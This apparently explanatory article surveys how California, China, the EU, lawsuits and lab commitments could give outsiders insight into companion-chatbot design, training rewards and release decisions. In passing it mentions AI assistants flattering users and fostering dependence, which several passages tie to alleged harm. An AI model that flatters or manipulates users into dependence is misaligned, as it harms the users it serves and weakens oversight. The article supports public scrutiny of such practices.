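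California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, addresses safety risks from companion chatbots. Operators must publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and, every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, which would have come closer to regulating engagement. The law lets injured users sue, but it doesn't require operators to disclose training rewards or release metrics.

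China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft from the country's internet regulator barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence. If the final text keeps that wording, it governs a product's purpose, unlike a requirement for break reminders. It could then cover both a reward for dependence and a release rule that favoured it. Enforcement would still be difficult, because a company that rewards return visits can say its goal is usefulness, and the regulator would need internal records to show otherwise.

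The European Union's AI Act has the most direct language. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, and an annex requires it to cover "what the model is designed to optimise for", the training methods and the reasons for key design choices. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also request documents and, in some circumstances, evaluate a model, possibly with access to its source code.

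The documentation should therefore cover the training objective, though a developer might try to satisfy the annex with a general phrase such as "helpful and safe responses". It is less certain to cover release metrics, since the annex describes a model and its training rather than the choice between finished candidates. The Commission's stronger powers to investigate concern systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission would have to argue that widespread manipulation or dependence was such a danger before using these powers to investigate an assistant's flattery. The documents are confidential, so the public would depend on the Commission's account of them.

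Lawsuits can give outsiders more access to a company's files. Digital Trends reports at least 13 suits against OpenAI over alleged harm from GPT-4o, and Axios reports that Florida has filed its own. If a case survives early challenges, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question staff under oath. A judge can order the company to hand over reward descriptions, test results and messages about a disputed release if they are relevant to the claims. But companies often obtain orders that keep such material confidential, and a settlement can end a case before the public sees any of it.

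Lawsuits about GPT-4o also concern past conduct, so they may establish what OpenAI rewarded or measured in 2024 and 2025 without showing whether it has stopped. Arizona's consumer-protection suit may cover more recent practice because it concerns what OpenAI told customers about ChatGPT's design. A settlement with a state could require regular outside assessments, as the Federal Trade Commission has required in privacy cases.

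*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord that provides for external auditors, but it has no legal force. These promises arose from fears about increasingly powerful systems, so the evaluators may spend all their time on cyberattacks and loss of control.

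OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study their consumer apps, and Transluce published a template of the contracts. This access let Transluce test the apps' behaviour, but not examine rewards or release decisions. An evaluator working inside OpenAI could examine both if the contract covered reward weights and rejected release candidates as well as dangerous capabilities.
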